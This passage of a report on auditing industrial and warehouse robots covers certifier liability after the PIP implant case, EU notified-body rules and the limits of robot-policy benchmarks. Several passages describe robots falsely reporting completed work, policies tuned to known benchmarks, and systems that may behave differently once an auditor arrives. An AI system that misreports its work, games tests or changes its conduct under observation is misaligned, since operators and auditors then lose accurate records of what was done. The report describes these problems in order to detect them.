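French courts have disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's responsibility. In February 2021, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered it to pay damages. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) says the court thought TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an obvious gap between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* says other appeal courts reached very different decisions that year, and that in May 2023 the Supreme Court overturned all or part of the rulings from three of them. The French lawyers Bandon-Tourret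 and Clarac write in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) that the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections or inspections prompted by the circumstances.

An operator can write unannounced visits, product checks and access to purchasing records into the audit contract, and ask the auditor to compare totals. It shouldn't rely on a court to rule afterwards that the auditor had these duties.

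Suppose a robot cell reports tightening four bolts on each of 10,000 car doors. It should have used at least 40,000 bolts, and more if it dropped any. If purchases and stock counts show that only 38,900 were used, at least 1,100 of the reported tightenings probably involved no new bolt. Checking this takes an afternoon and needs no access to the robot. The comparison would miss a bolt put in the wrong hole, because the total would still be right.

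### Notified bodies under the Machinery Regulation

Notified bodies also assess some machinery, but manufacturers can assess most industrial robots themselves and declare that they conform. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a notified body must take part in assessing a short list of machines and safety components. It must also take part in assessing products on a second list if the manufacturer does not fully follow the relevant harmonised standards, which are technical standards that EU law recognises.

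The short list includes safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the notified body has to assess only the built-in systems. A robot might need this assessment if it uses a learning system to detect people and slow the arm, but would not normally need it for a model that only decides how to grip a box.

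For products on the short list, a manufacturer can have one example of a design examined, a single machine verified, or its whole quality system approved. If it has its quality system approved, the notified body audits it periodically and may also visit unannounced. EU medical device law was tightened after the PIP scandal and now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. The Regulation adds some protection, since the pay of the body's senior managers and assessors must not depend on the number of assessments or their results. The 2017 ruling on TÜV Rheinland interpreted the former medical devices directive, so it does not settle what a notified body must do for machinery.

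None of these procedures checks whether a tote reached station 3. Public inspections of workplace robots also deal mainly with safety, and no official programme appears to send inspectors into warehouses to check completion claims. NIST's April 2026 proposal for humanoid robots, for example, would measure them on a standard apparatus, not on a customer's orders.

### Outside tests of robot software

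Researchers and companies have also built shared tests for the policies that control robots. A buyer may see results from these tests long before any audit of live work.

RoboArena's blind comparisons of two policies reduce favouritism. According to Wan and colleagues, the organisers combine the judges' preferences into a ranking. However, a ranking doesn't show how often a robot succeeds. A policy could win 70% of its comparisons and still fail most tasks if the policies it was compared with usually did worse.

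RoboChallenge lets developers test their policies on a shared set of physical robots, so differences between laboratories' equipment affect the results less. A developer can keep a policy secret by running it on their own computers and sending commands to the robot, but then the host can't be sure that the same version made every attempt or that no person helped.

PhAIL measures the time a robot takes to succeed, which is closer to what an operator pays for. The result depends heavily on how failures are counted. Suppose one robot completes five of ten attempts in 10 seconds each, while another completes all ten in 15 seconds each. An average over successes alone would favour the first robot. It is fairer to report the share of all attempts completed within 10 seconds, 20 seconds and so on.

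NVIDIA's RoboLab uses simulation because real tests are expensive, slow and hard to reproduce. Yang (2026), in *NVIDIA shares how to evaluate general-purpose robot policies for real-world deployment*, describes its first set of 120 tabletop tasks. In one run, the robot put all the plastic bottles in a bin, as required, but also put in an orange, and the run still counted as a success. A warehouse that used the same end-state condition could send customers items they hadn't ordered. RoboLab does log events such as grasping the wrong object, so a reader who looks beyond the success rate can find such errors.

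| Test | What the design does well | What a warehouse still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | Hides which policy is which | The actual success rate |
| RoboChallenge | Gives developers the same robots | Results with its own goods and equipment |
| PhAIL | Takes speed into account | Damage, wrong items and human help |
| RoboLab | Repeats many tasks cheaply and logs errors | Whether simulated results hold on a real robot |

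All four benchmarks have two problems. Developers can tune a policy to a test that everyone knows, and Yang says scores above 90% on a fixed benchmark no longer distinguish the better systems. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. In Yang's example, a 90% success rate over 70 attempts is consistent with a true rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. These benchmarks can help an operator decide which robots to try, but they can't replace checking a sample of the operator's own finished tasks.

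### Practical objections to an audit

The most obvious objection is cost. In a hypothetical budget, 400 checks at six minutes each take 40 hours, repeating 80 of them takes 8, and planning and reporting take another 40. At €120 an hour, the audit costs about €10,600. If the site has 3,600 false claims a year and each costs €15 to correct, they cost €54,000 a year. The audit then pays for itself if it helps prevent about a fifth of those claims. A smaller site could do the ordinary checks itself and hire an outsider only to repeat a random share of them.

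To judge whether a case of hinges is in a tote, an auditor needs the completion claims, their times, the software version and the record of human help. It doesn't need the robot's source code or trained model, which vendors may object to revealing as trade secrets. If a dispute is about the cause of a failure, a specialist can read the detailed logs at the vendor's office under a confidentiality agreement. The audit report should list anything the vendor withheld, so that readers don't assume the missing records showed no problems.

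Workers also have reason to worry, since a record of every intervention shows who was working where, and how fast. The auditor can replace names with codes, and the operator can promise in writing not to use the data for discipline. Staff or their representatives should see the plan before the audit starts. These steps protect workers and make the audit more accurate, because a worker who fears blame for a jammed tote may free it without reporting it.

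Robots and people may also behave differently during a visit. In the Gujarat experiment, plants under both sets of rules knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have run their filters harder on those days. Even if a visit is unannounced, a vendor watching through the robots' cameras could respond within minutes of the auditor's arrival. The auditor can therefore start by checking tasks that finished in the hour before it arrived, if the totes are still there. It can also compare the robots' cycle times and use of remote drivers that day with their baseline. If the robots slow down and the number of remote drivers doubles, the results probably don't represent ordinary work.

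Software updates can make an audit out of date soon after it ends. The contract can list the changes that require a new check, such as a new grasping model, a new map or a change to the rule for reporting "finished". Stopping all updates would be impractical and could delay a safety fix. After a listed change, the operator draws a new random sample of finished tasks and stops quoting the old audit result for the new version. The vendor should also keep the audited version available where that is safe, so the operator can go back to it if the new one does worse.
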